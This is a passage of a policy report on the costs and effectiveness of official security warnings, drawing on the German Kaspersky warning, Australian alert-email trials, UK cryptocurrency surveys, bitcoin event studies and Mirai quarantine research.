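The most obvious reply to Cortez is that binding rules take too long. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties take effect. OpenClaw, by its own count, gained over three million users in about five months. This objection is strongest when a new kind of product first appears. Once a general rule is in force, it applies to the next viral product from the day of its release, while an agency that relies on advisories has to start again each time. An agency may not even need a new rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that fast-moving technology requires equally fast lawmaking, and Italy's order against DeepSeek used an existing power.

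A rule can also require the wrong thing. Herley's own examples include websites that forced users to choose long passwords with special characters. Those requirements did nothing against phishing or against malware that records what people type, and a six-digit PIN would often have been enough on a site that locked accounts after several wrong guesses. An advisory with the same mistake would have wasted less of people's time, because they could have ignored it.

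Regulators face a further difficulty with AI agents because some of the risks have no known fix. A rule could require an agent to ask before it sends money or deletes files, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection, so an order to eliminate it would effectively ban many ordinary uses of agents. If officials do not want a ban, they have to tell users about the remaining risk.

Finally, some software has no seller to regulate. Volunteers in several countries may write it and give it away, and anyone can copy or alter it. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, partly because its drafters did not want to impose a manufacturer's duties on unpaid programmers. An order against the original developers of an open-source agent might improve the official version, but it would not change the copies already on people's computers. Regulators could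 still place duties on companies that host the software or distribute its add-ons. But for someone who downloads a copy and runs it at home, a warning may be the only official measure available.

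## The case that official warnings can do harm

An official warning can seriously damage a company even though nobody has to obey it. Customers may leave before the company has answered the accusation, and a later correction may not bring them back. Some researchers also worry that warnings harm users, by making a product more tempting or by becoming so frequent that people stop paying attention to them. The damage to companies is easier to document, but it is hard to tell how much of it the warning causes.

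### Publicity as punishment

Gellhorn (1973), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, argued that a US agency can punish a company just by naming it in public. Before fining a company, an agency normally has to show that the company broke a law and give it a chance to respond, but it can issue a press release without doing either. In Gellhorn's most extreme example, the Food and Drug Administration ruined the maker of Bon Vivant soup by announcing that certain cans contained botulin, a deadly toxin. The case shows how powerful a warning can be, but it is a poor example of abuse because the agency was trying to prevent deaths.

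Gellhorn accepted that agencies should warn people about serious and imminent danger. He was more critical of agencies that used publicity to punish companies or push them into a settlement, sometimes because they had no other legal way to do it. The harm to the company is the same in both cases. It depends partly on how much the company relies on its reputation, so sellers of security software are especially vulnerable.

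The way an agency presents a warning can also mislead people. The committee behind the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking met in an underground room and kept its records in locked vaults. Officials released the report on a Saturday, apparently to get it into the Sunday papers. Many people concluded that the committee had found new proof that cigarettes cause cancer, when it had only reviewed earlier studies. Its conclusion was correct, and the tobacco industry had been able to submit evidence and influence who sat on the committee. An agency that presented a mistaken warning the same way could do a lot of harm.

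Gellhorn wanted agencies to write rules requiring officials, before naming a company, to check that they had the authority, that the facts were accurate, that no better alternative existed and that the likely harm was justified. If such rules proved inadequate, he favored remedies from the courts and Congress, including a wider right to sue the government for damages. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, had commissioned his study and adopted a recommendation based on it, *Adverse Agency Publicity*. *Adverse Agency Publicity* accepts that publicity is often necessary where nothing else would work as well, but objects to publicity that is "erroneous, misleading or excessive".

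Nearly four decades later, Cortez (2011), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, still called for agencies to publish standards. He also wanted Congress to classify publicity used as a punishment as "final agency action", which companies can generally challenge in court under US administrative law. Judges could then ask whether the agency had abused its discretion.

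A warning can ruin a small company that depends on its reputation and have no effect on a large one that ignores it, so this complaint is compatible with Cortez's other one, that informal threats turn into weak defaults. To address both problems, he proposes giving agencies stronger formal powers so that they need informal ones less.

A formal decision also gives a company something to challenge in court. According to WinFuture's *Anthropic-Sperre* (2026), a US court ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had violated the constitution by blacklisting the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to release its models for autonomous weapons. If officials had only advised people against using Anthropic's products, the company might have found it harder to get a ruling.

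Counting the developer's losses can change whether a warning is worthwhile. In the earlier example of an AI agent with a million users, a warning produced a net benefit of $80,000, excluding its effect on the developer. If the developer earns $5 a year from each user and the warning drives away 100,000 of them, it loses $500,000 a year, more than six times that benefit. If those users switch to a rival product, the rival gains much of what the developer loses and society as a whole loses far less, but the warning is still unfair to the developer if it was wrong.

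### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to replace antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, the agency had never before publicly warned about a manufacturer's entire product segment. The BSI (2022) rated the risk "high".

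Antivirus software has sweeping permissions on a computer and keeps a permanent, encrypted connection to the manufacturer's servers, which customers cannot inspect. The BSI feared that Kaspersky might use this access to attack its customers, that the Russian state might force it to, or that someone might misuse its systems without its knowledge. The agency did not identify a flaw in the software or an actual attack. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had advised against the products without proof of a concrete threat.

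On the same day, Kaspersky (2022) objected that the BSI had acted "on political grounds" without making a technical assessment. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, dismissed the claims as speculation in an open letter, *Collateral Damage*. Some independent experts were also critical. The security consultancy Secorvo (2022) agreed that antivirus software would be an ideal route for an attack, but pointed out that no intelligence service planning one would wait for weeks. Some still suspect a political motive, partly because the BSI coordinated closely with the interior ministry, but heise online reports that nobody has substantiated this.

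On 21 March, Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order against the warning, and the court refused on 1 April. BornCity's *OLG court ruling* reports that the higher court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April. Section 7 of the BSI Act allowed the agency to warn about security vulnerabilities. The Cologne judges read that term broadly enough to cover antivirus software because of its permissions, and held that people can reasonably use such software only if they trust the manufacturer. The higher court accepted that manipulating Kaspersky's software could support spying or sabotage against Germany, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*.

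These were summary rulings in urgent proceedings. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) refused to hear Kaspersky's complaint on 2 June 2022 because the company had not yet brought a full case in the lower courts. The court's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) notes that the main question was still undecided and that judges would need to establish facts about the software's security to settle it. Kaspersky could have brought a full case. A model answer for law students from Mohr Siebeck (2023), based on a similar dispute, explains that a company can sue for the withdrawal of a warning with no filing deadline. As of February 2026, the Cologne court knew of no such case.

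Gellhorn's objection therefore applies only partly to Germany. Two courts considered Kaspersky's arguments within about six weeks, but by then its customers had read the warning.

The BSI still maintains the warning. Section 13 of the BSI Act, a newer provision, requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. In January 2026, Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's head of European public affairs, demanded the warning's removal in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, arguing that the feared attacks had not happened and that the company had passed further security audits. He quoted minutes of a BSI leadership meeting in which one official said that withdrawing the warning would "raise doubts for no reason". According to Michels, the department responsible had proposed removing it.

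The official's remark supports Brito's suspicion that regulators protect their reputations instead of correcting mistakes. But Michels was lobbying for his employer, and the agency's vice-president also says in the passage he quotes that the reasons for the warning still applied. Four years without an attack is only modest evidence that the software is safe, because the BSI was worried about a rare attack that Russia might save for a crisis.

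Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager failed worldwide in October 2026 after drone attacks in Russia, according to WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026). Kaspersky said the core protection on customers' computers kept working. The failures suggest that the war could disrupt services for customers far from Russia, although they were not the sabotage the BSI had feared.

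### How much business the warning cost

Kaspersky's German business fell by around 80% in four years, and its office there shrank from about 100 employees to about 60. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026) takes these figures from the magazine Der Spiegel, which attributed the decline to many rapid cancellations. Kaspersky estimates the damage to itself and its partners to be in the high hundreds of millions of euros.

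Neither figure measures the effect of the warning, because many Germans had a reason to drop a Russian security product once the invasion began. Kaspersky told the Constitutional Court that its sales had fallen before the warning but that marketing had made up for the loss. It did not explain what its marketing achieved after the warning. The judges also found that its figures for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts for the same date.

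Other countries are an imperfect comparison for Germany. Italy told its public bodies to replace or restrict Kaspersky's software in the same month, and Romania barred its public authorities from buying Russian antivirus products that December. A researcher could still compare household subscriptions in Germany with those in a country whose government did not warn consumers, but German news coverage may have reached people there too.

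The clearest evidence that the warning itself had an effect is that Eintracht Frankfurt, a football club Kaspersky sponsored, ended its contract the same day and gave the warning as the reason, in a statement quoted on a University of Calgary student blog. But another German club, Schalke 04, had dropped the Russian gas company Gazprom as its sponsor two weeks earlier without any cybersecurity warning, so the BSI probably sped up a decision that Frankfurt might have made anyway. Secorvo also describes hectic activity in the IT departments of many companies and public bodies after the warning. It seems likely that the warning caused a substantial part of the German decline, but nobody can say whether it was a quarter or three-quarters.

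The US sales ban of 2024 left customers less choice, because even those who trusted Kaspersky could not keep a fully working product without updates. The ban's effect is also hard to isolate. Kaspersky had about 9% of the US consumer security market in early 2014, but by 2024, before the ban, its founder was saying that the US accounted for only a small share of its customers. The German figures suggest that a warning and a war together can greatly shrink a company's business without a ban.

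A warning can also leave users worse off if they follow only part of it. Someone who deletes an antivirus program and installs nothing else may be more exposed than before. The BSI anticipated this and told people to replace the software before switching it off, though it declined to recommend an alternative. Michels claims that several companies suffered ransomware attacks after the warning led them to leave Kaspersky. This does not show that switching made them more vulnerable, since companies that stayed with Kaspersky may have suffered attacks too.

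### Can a warning make a product more attractive?

The best-known evidence that warnings can backfire comes from advertising. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, ran four experiments in which people saw an advertisement with or without a warning about side effects. In one, smokers saw a cigarette advertisement. Those who saw a health warning with it bought less than those who didn't if they could buy soon afterwards, but more if there was a delay. The researchers found the same reversal with an artificial sweetener.

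The researchers also tested advertisements for hair loss and erectile dysfunction drugs. When people believed that a drug was not yet on sale, a warning about its side effects made them trust it more and rate it more highly. The researchers' explanation is that people think more abstractly about things distant in time, so they care less about the side effects and more about the advertiser's honesty in mentioning them.

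This explanation does not apply well to official advisories. The warnings in the experiments were part of the seller's own message, so the seller got credit for being frank. When a regulator criticises an app, the developer has done nothing to earn that credit. The finding applies better to a developer who writes on the download page that an AI agent is experimental and may delete files. A user who returns a week later might remember that the developer was honest but forget the warning.

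Warnings may also attract people who resent being told what to do or who find danger exciting. Bushman and Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, found that warning labels increased people's interest in violent films and television programmes, whereas labels that only described the content did not. For viewers who enjoy violence, a warning is also a sign that the film has what they want. Software warnings can work the same way only when the danger is a sign of something users want. An official warning that an AI agent can take control of a computer might appeal to someone looking for a powerful agent, but a warning that it leaks passwords probably would not.

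Some cryptocurrency owners have said they wanted to buy more after seeing an official alert, so warnings may backfire outside the laboratory too. But US cigarette sales fell sharply after the Surgeon General's report, despite its dramatic release. An agency can reduce the risk of backfire by describing the specific harm and leaving out language that makes the product sound powerful.

### Warning fatigue

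The evidence that people stop paying attention to repeated warnings is stronger. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their phones became much less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access. The decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

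These people saw similar warnings repeatedly during a task, whereas someone might see only one advisory about a product. With advisories, fatigue is more likely to build up across products. A person who has read that a chatbot, a doorbell and a video app are dangerous, and has not been harmed by any of them, may not read the notice about an AI agent.

Fatigue affects some warnings more than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about website certificates, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. The certificate warnings were often false alarms, which suggests that an agency can protect its credibility by warning less often and about clearer dangers. However, the two kinds of warning also looked different, which may explain some of the gap.

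### Whom agencies choose to name

An agency that can choose its targets may choose unfairly. Kaspersky and DeepSeek, which have both been prominent subjects of official warnings, come from countries that Western governments regard as rivals. Officials may find it easier to criticise a foreign company than a domestic one that employs voters and has access to ministers. A small open-source project is also an easy target because it may have no lawyers or press office, while a large company can often negotiate before an agency publishes a warning.

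There are also legitimate reasons to treat foreign companies differently. The BSI was concerned that Moscow could compel Kaspersky to act, a risk that a German competitor would not have posed. The agency also did not warn about every company with Russian links. Members of parliament asked why it had singled out Kaspersky and not Protelion, a German firm with a Russian parent company. In an answer published by the Bundestag, the government said that it had not seemed necessary to investigate Protelion's product more deeply, and that the BSI had no indication that federal offices planned to use it. By that explanation, the agency considered how widely a product was likely to spread as well as where it came from.

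To detect bias, researchers would have to compare products with similar flaws and similar numbers of users, and check whether agencies named the foreign or volunteer-run ones more often. Counting warnings by nationality would not be enough. Researchers would also need to include cases in which officials knew of a problem but issued no warning, and agencies rarely publish those.

### The cost of saying nothing

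Silence can also mislead people, who may assume a product is safe if no agency has criticised it. Some of the BSI's critics complained that it had warned about Kaspersky far too late. The US government had told its own agencies to remove the software in 2017, more than four years earlier. If an agency waits for proof of an attack before issuing a warning, people may already have been harmed.

Agencies can reduce the harm of a mistaken warning by publishing their evidence and saying what would change their minds. The BSI gave its reasons in the warning, but its reply on FragDenStaat (2022) shows that it released only part of its internal files, and only after a freedom-of-information request five months later. Earlier disclosure might have either eased or confirmed the suspicion of political motives. If a warning turns out to be wrong, the agency should publicise the correction as widely as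 the original.

A review date helps only if the review is serious. Germany's six-month rule is stricter than anything Gellhorn's agencies faced, but the BSI itself decides whether to keep its warning. An outside reviewer would have less reason to defend the original decision.

Germany has also moved towards Cortez's remedy. In October 2026 its parliament passed a law that will let the BSI have insecure digital products removed from the market (Löw 2026, *CRA-Gesetz*). The agency will then be able to act against some dangerous products without relying on publicity.

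Kaspersky has lobbied for a tighter limit that would let the BSI warn only about flaws that a software update can fix, according to Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024). This would leave officials less room for political judgement, but it would also stop them from warning about a manufacturer they had good reason to distrust. They also couldn't warn about prompt injection in AI agents, which no update can yet fully prevent.

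## Do people see warnings and heed them? Evidence from cryptocurrency and official alerts

The earlier calculations used invented figures for how many users hear of an advisory and how many of those change their behavior. Real figures are scarce, and the best ones come from an Australian trial of alert emails, British surveys of cryptocurrency owners and a study of bitcoin prices. None of this research follows the same people from hearing an official warning to acting on it.

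### The Australian email trial

The Australian Cyber Security Centre runs a free service that emails subscribers when a new online threat appears, with advice on how to avoid it. On 27 February 2020, it sent all subscribers an email about the previous year's main threats, randomly assigning each person one of six versions. Some versions had an icon at the top with an instruction either to act quickly or to check and change something. Half had a banner with a request to pass the email on. *On the alert* (2021), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, describes the results.

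The table converts the results into head counts for the service's 57,000 or so subscribers, using the best-performing design for each outcome.

| What subscribers did | Plain email | Best design | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 43.0% (24,500) | 44.6% (25,400) | 940 |
| Clicked a link | 2.9% (1,680) | 3.6% (2,030) | 350 |
| Clicked to print or save it | 0.9% (540) | 1.6% (910) | 370 |
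| Shared it | 0.3% (170) | 0.8% (490) | 320 |

Some of these gains are more certain than others. According to their *Technical appendix* (2021), the researchers analysed half the data, then repeated the analysis on the other half, which covered 27,154 people. The banner clearly increased sharing in both halves. The evidence that an icon led more people to click is weaker. In the second half, a gain as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the icon had no effect. The increase in opening was even less certain.

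An opening rate of 43% is high for a government email, but the recipients had signed up for it. They made up roughly 0.2% of Australia's population and were probably more careful than average. Sharing did not extend the audience much. If each of the 490 people who shared the email had sent it to ten others, it would have reached another 4,900 people, fewer than a tenth of the number already on the list. More than 490 people may have shared it, because the researchers could not see when someone used the ordinary "forward" button.

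Clicks are also a poor measure of protection. Most links led to further information, so a person could click and do nothing, or follow the advice in the email without clicking. The content was also old, because the agency did not want to experiment with an urgent alert. Its ten most recent alerts had an average opening rate of 49%, so live warnings may be opened somewhat more often.

The trial's main limitation is that every group received an email, so it can show which design attracted more attention but not whether the alert made anyone safer than no alert would have. The Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government estimated that the banner and an icon would have produced more than 7,000 extra shares over the 23 alerts sent in 2019. That estimate assumes the banner would work as well the twenty-third time as the first, which is doubtful because people quickly get used to repeated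 warnings.

### From intention to action

The same team ran a second trial that came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers used a newsletter to invite about 2.4 million small and medium-sized businesses to take a survey on cyber security, but only 1,553 people (0.06% of those invited) started it. They then randomly assigned 1,186 of these people to receive no advice or one of three versions of advice on spotting fake emails, updating software and backing up data.

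The advice improved people's intentions. Among those who received it, 87% said they would definitely check for software updates in the next week or already had a system for doing so, compared with 79% of those who did not. For backups, the figures were 88% and 82%. Scores on a test of spotting fake emails barely changed, except perhaps among people who had answered a quiz question before reading the advice.

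Three weeks later, the researchers detected no difference in what the businesses reported doing. In the group without advice, 91% said they updated their software automatically or frequently, compared with 93% to 95% in the groups with advice. For backups, the figure was 82% without advice and 78% to 84% with it.

Only about 230 people answered the follow-up questions, including 51 in the group that had received no advice. A sample that small could easily miss an improvement of five percentage points. Most of these businesses also said they already followed the advice, which left little room for improvement. The trial therefore does not show that the advice failed, but it is a reason not to assume that people are safer because more of them intend to follow advice.

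### What people in Britain say about crypto warnings

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has warned for years that people who buy cryptocurrencies should be prepared to lose all their money. It also pays for regular surveys to find out whether people know about its warnings. Because most of these warnings are general, the surveys are a useful test of the mildest kind of advisory.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,568 adults in January 2021 for the FCA's *Research Note* (2021), and 78% had heard of cryptocurrency. About one in ten of those knew of the warnings on the FCA's website. Among people who knew of the warnings, 43% said the warnings had discouraged them from buying, and 44% said the warnings had made no difference.

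Multiplying these shares gives about 3.4% of all adults, or 1.7 million people, who said a warning had discouraged them. That is a lot for such a cheap measure, given that an estimated 2.3 million people owned cryptocurrency at the time. But the 43% comes from only about 200 respondents, so the true share could be about seven percentage points higher or lower. Most of those who said they were discouraged had probably never owned any cryptocurrency, and some would not have bought it anyway.

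The results look much worse in the FCA's *Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)* (2025). YouGov surveyed 1,361 current and former cryptocurrency owners, and 38% knew of the alerts. Of those, 59% said the alerts had made no difference to their decisions. Another 19% said the alerts had encouraged them to find out more about cryptocurrencies, and 12% said the alerts had encouraged them to buy more.

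| | January 2021 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Everyone who had heard of crypto | Current and past owners |
| Knew of the warnings | About 10% | 38% |
| No effect, among those who knew | 44% | 59% |
| Discouraged from buying | 43% | At most about 22% |
| Encouraged to find out more | Not published for this group | 19% |
| Encouraged to buy more | Not published for this group | 12% |

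The two surveys asked different groups, so they don't show that awareness almost quadrupled or that the warnings became less effective. Owners have more reason to come across a warning about crypto, and they have already decided to buy at least once. Among owners alone, awareness rose from about a third in 2022 to 43% in 2024, then fell to 38% in 2025.

The FCA does not state in its 2025 commentary how many owners the alerts discouraged, but at most about 22% could have said that an alert discouraged them or made them want to sell. People who chose "discouraged" or "wanted to sell" could not choose any other answer, and 59% chose "no impact" while 19% chose "find out more".

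### What the surveys miss

A survey of cryptocurrency owners leaves out the people a warning stopped from buying, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 people are about to buy their first cryptocurrency when they see an alert, and 200 of them decide not to buy. The alert has reduced purchases by 20%, but a later survey of owners would include only the other 800 and miss that effect. The bias is less serious for people who bought and then sold, because the FCA's sample includes past owners.

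The 2021 survey probably has the opposite bias. People who never intended to buy cryptocurrency can easily say that a warning discouraged them, because the warning matches what they already thought. In the 2025 survey, people without cryptocurrency mostly gave reasons that did not require an official warning, most often that they did not understand how it worked (22%), followed by that it was too risky (17%).

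People may also misremember. Someone asked whether they know of alerts on the FCA's website may say yes because it sounds plausible, or because they are thinking of a newspaper article. What people say about the alerts' effect can also change with the market. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of owners who said the alerts had made no difference rose from 47% to 59%, and the share who wanted to buy more fell from 18% to 12%. The alerts seem unlikely to have changed enough to explain this. People may have been less enthusiastic about crypto, since the share of owners who reported a good experience and expected to buy more also fell.

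For the same reason, the 12% who wanted to buy more are not proof that warnings backfire. They were about 60 people, some of whom may already have been planning to buy more. This result still deserves some attention because laboratory experiments show that warnings can increase interest in a product. In 2021 the FCA also found that people who had acquired their cryptocurrency within the past year were slightly more likely than earlier buyers to say a warning had led them to learn more or to buy.

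A better explanation for the lack of response may be that most owners already know the information in the warnings. In 2025, 66% of people who had bought cryptocurrency said they had expected no protection if something went wrong, and 62% of owners called it a risk they were prepared to take. Another warning that crypto is risky gives these people no new reason to sell. It would be more useful to the 13% who wrongly believed they would receive compensation for losses. That share was 20% among owners aged 18 to 34, which suggests the FCA could make its warnings more effective by aiming them at younger buyers.

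### How bitcoin's price responded

Market prices can be used to study the effect of official statements without relying on people's memories. In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, Auer and Claessens (2018) collected 151 news events from Reuters, dating from January 2015 through June 2018, and compared bitcoin's price before and after each one. This method is called an event study. The idea is that investors trade as soon as they learn something important, so an unusual price movement shows how much the news mattered to them.

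When the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a proposed bitcoin fund in March 2017, bitcoin's price fell by 16% in the five minutes around the announcement. On average, bad regulatory news came with a price fall of about 3% over 24 hours. Prices often started to move several hours before Reuters published the story, probably because some traders had already heard the news.

To allow for such leaks, the two economists also measured the price change from two days before each event to eight days after it. They scored each event by whether it pointed to tougher or looser regulation, and compared days with and without news. The estimates below come from *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (Auer and Claessens, 2020), a slightly updated version of the study. The ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors, cover the values that fit the data reasonably well.

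| Type of news | Estimated change in bitcoin's price over ten days | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General warning to the public | −1.1% | −4.1% to +1.8% |
| Tighter limits on links with banks and regulated markets | −5.8% | −9.4% to −2.2% |
| Stricter rules on money laundering or crypto exchanges | −7.7% | −11.7% to −3.6% |
| Unfavourable legal status, such as a ban | −17.3% | −24.2% to −10.4% |

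General warnings were the most common type of news in the collection but had no statistically detectable effect. News about legal status had by far the largest effect. It included bans, decisions to treat cryptocurrencies as securities (investments such as shares, which are subject to strict rules) and statements that they were not currencies. The price rose when governments announced special legal frameworks for crypto, which investors probably expected to be milder than securities law.

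Auer and Claessens conclude that general warnings "have no effect", which is stronger than their estimate allows. A fall of 3% would fit both the data on warnings and the data on limits to banking links. The ten-day periods also overlap, so a single large price swing appears in the data many times. Unless researchers correct for this, it usually makes estimates look too precise, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the table shows.

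Timing could also hide a warning's effect, as it can with viral apps. Officials are most likely to warn the public when prices are rising quickly and inexperienced buyers are rushing in. If a warning held a price rise to 2% when it would otherwise have been 5%, a simple comparison with ordinary days could miss the effect.

### Is price a fair measure of adoption?

Many small owners can sell their bitcoin without moving its price, and a fall in the price does not necessarily mean that fewer people own it. The median British owner held £300 of cryptocurrency in early 2021. If 100,000 people with that amount had read a warning and sold everything, their sales would have totalled £30 million, a tiny amount in a market worth hundreds of billions. A consumer regulator would consider that a great success, but it would not show up in a study of prices.

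The share of British adults who owned cryptocurrency fell from 12% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, even though bitcoin's price rose sharply between the two surveys. Those who still owned it tended to hold larger amounts.

Prices also reflect what investors expect other people to do. News of a ban can push the price down within minutes, before any consumer has closed an account, because traders expect fewer buyers. A general warning that repeats well-known risks gives professional traders little reason to change their forecasts, even if it persuades some beginners to stay away. The lack of a price reaction is therefore good evidence that traders did not expect warnings to matter much, but weaker evidence that no consumer listened.

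Auer and Claessens also measured something closer to adoption, the number of bitcoin addresses that contain funds. An address is like an account number, and one person can have several. They combined the three influential types of news into an index and compared the number of addresses in the 30 days before and after each change in the index. They estimate that news as serious as a ban came with a fall of roughly 19% in addresses. They left general warnings out of the index because these had not moved the price, so their study cannot show whether warnings reduced the number of users, though the same data could be used to test this.

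Other research casts some doubt on how much even binding measures change behaviour. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, describe the international evidence as limited and mixed. They cite Feinstein and Werbach (2021), who found no sign in trading activity that regulation led traders to enter or leave a country's market. So prices may react to rules that have little effect on where people trade.

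### Warnings and waiting periods at the point of purchase

Since October 2023, firms that promote cryptocurrency to British consumers have had to include risk warnings and check whether the investment is appropriate for the customer. These rules are binding, but the warnings show what happens when the message appears next to the product instead of on a regulator's website. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) summarises the online experiments in which the FCA tested several designs before introducing the warnings.

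The first experiment, with 6,618 people, compared the usual small-print warning, "your capital is at risk", with bold text on a red background that told people they could lose all their money. People who saw the new warnings understood the risks better and were less likely to say they would recommend the investment to a friend. No version of the new warning worked better than the others, including one that mentioned how few people buy such investments, so a plain statement of the possible loss seems to have been enough.

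In the second experiment, 4,008 people saw a short set of questions and answers about the risks, and some also faced friction such as boxes to tick or fill in. The information improved understanding, but the friction added almost nothing.

Friction made more difference in the third experiment. British investors can buy some high-risk products only if they certify that they are wealthy or experienced. Only about 16% of people in a separate survey said they met the criteria, yet more than half of those who saw the standard form certified themselves. Asking people to tick the specific criterion they met, and then to write down their evidence, reduced that share, though it stayed well above 16%. About a quarter of those asked for evidence abandoned the process, and some of them may have been eligible.

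The researchers also tried making people wait before they could submit the form. The delay brought no clear further reduction, but they tested it only in combination with the other steps, so it might have had more effect by itself. All the choices in these experiments were hypothetical. A person who expects to double their money may be less patient, or less easily put off, than someone filling in a survey.

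The waiting period that the FCA eventually required for crypto is much longer. When a new customer asks to see an offer they can act on, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. The firm must then make it as easy to leave as to continue. In *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules*, the FCA found that every firm it reviewed had introduced the wait, so the rule changed what firms do. To measure its effect on customers, researchers would need to know how many people gave up during the 24 hours and did not later buy from another firm.

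There is little evidence that the new rules caused the fall in ownership from 12% to 8%. The waiting period applies only to new customers, and just 5% of the owners in the 2025 survey had first bought cryptocurrency after October 2024. Of the people who remembered seeing a crypto advertisement, only 36% remembered a clear statement that they could lose all their money, up from 32% a year earlier. Some of the rest may have seen illegal advertisements with no warning, or ones that appeared before the rules took effect.

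Regulation can also weaken the message that a product is dangerous. Belton and colleagues asked 10,817 people to divide an imaginary £1,000 between cash, bitcoin and three other investments. People who learned that crypto was regulated put more into bitcoin than those who learned that it was unregulated, taking the money from other investments, not from cash. Many misunderstood which protections they would have, even after reading an explanation. Every participant received one description or the other, so we cannot tell whether "unregulated" put people off or "regulated" reassured them. Either way, when a regulator replaces a warning with binding rules, some people the warning had discouraged may decide to buy.

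### General warnings compared with specific ones

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that general warnings about crypto have little effect. Most owners who knew of the FCA's alerts said they made no difference, and bitcoin's price did not visibly react to such warnings. None of these studies directly compares general warnings with advisories that name one product, so they don't show whether naming a product would work better. Auer and Claessens compare general warnings with measures that were usually both more specific and legally binding. For example, the price fell when Japan's financial regulator ordered six exchanges to improve their checks against money laundering in June 2018, but the order named particular firms and had the force of law.

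One episode suggests that the prospect of legal action can affect trading before any law changes. When Chinese officials hinted at strict regulation of bitcoin in early 2017, trading shifted heavily towards other Asian currencies. In February the central bank said it had warned exchanges that it could close them if they broke the rules. This fits Wu's argument that a threat can work when people believe the agency will carry it out. It also shows a limit of national action, since much of the trading appears to have moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

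Specific warnings are probably more useful than general ones, because most crypto owners know that the market is risky but know much less about the firms they use. Of those who had used an exchange, 34% did not know whether it was registered in Britain or overseas, and another 25% could not remember. An alert that a particular exchange is unauthorised would tell these people something new, and the obvious response would be to use a different one. The FCA has issued more than 2,300 alerts since the promotion rules began, but its survey asks about crypto alerts as a whole, so it cannot show whether alerts about particular firms worked better.

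Specific advice still has to reach people and lead them to act. The Australian alerts described particular threats and told readers what to do, yet fewer than 4% of subscribers clicked for more information. The practical advice to small businesses improved their intentions but had no detectable effect on their behaviour three weeks later. An alert about one firm or app also has a smaller potential audience than a general warning, so it needs to reach the product's users.

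Low reach reduces a warning's benefit even when the response is reasonable. In the earlier example of an AI agent with a million users, the warning produced a net benefit of $80,000 if it reached 40% of them. If it reached only 10%, the level of awareness the FCA found in 2021 among people who had heard of crypto, the net benefit would fall to $5,000. Putting the warning in the product itself, as browsers do for dangerous websites, would reach far more users.

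An agency with an email alert service like Australia's could test whether people heed warnings. It could send half of its subscribers a general reminder about updates and the other half an alert naming one vulnerable program, then ask the program's developer how many people in each group had installed the fix. If all 57,000 subscribers used the program and 10% of the general-reminder group updated it, an 11% update rate in the other group would be a large enough difference to detect reliably. The agency would need subscribers' consent to match the records, and the result would apply only to people who sign up for security emails. But the test would measure whether people fixed their software, which can't be determined from clicks or bitcoin prices.

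## Does a warning need something behind it? Evidence from connected devices

An internet provider can often see that a customer has an infected device, contact that customer and check later whether the infection has gone. This makes providers' customers a good group for testing whether a message works on its own. In three studies, researchers from Delft University of Technology compared customers who received only an email with customers whose provider also cut off most of their internet access. The second group had to deal with the message to get full access back.

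### How Mirai spreads

Mirai is malicious software that appeared in 2016 and infects connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers. An infected device scans the internet for others and tries to log in with factory-set passwords, which many owners never change. Criminals can then use thousands of infected devices to flood a single website with traffic until it fails.

The Mirai malware usually runs only in a device's memory, so switching the device off and on removes it. The device can be reinfected until the owner changes the password or disconnects it from the public internet. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory and restarted them. The malware stopped running on all seven, but six were reinfected once they were back online, the slowest in an average of 47 minutes.

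Good instructions for removing Mirai are hard to write because an internet provider can usually tell that something in a home is infected, but not which device. So the advice has to cover everything from a printer to a security camera.

### The first trial

The researchers studied 220 customers with infected devices at a European provider with several million subscribers. They randomly assigned 123 of them to three groups. The provider quarantined 40, emailed 40 and told 43 nothing for two weeks. The other 97 were not randomly assigned. They had gone through quarantine in the preceding months, with older instructions.

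Customers in quarantine could open only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of antivirus tools. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and listed steps for removing it. Customers could restore their full connection immediately by filling in a form saying what they had done to remove the infection. Nobody checked their answers, but customers who kept returning to quarantine lost this option.

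The researchers counted a customer as clean if the infection disappeared within 14 days and was not detected again for another 21 days. They also tracked customers on two of the provider's other networks, who received no notice.

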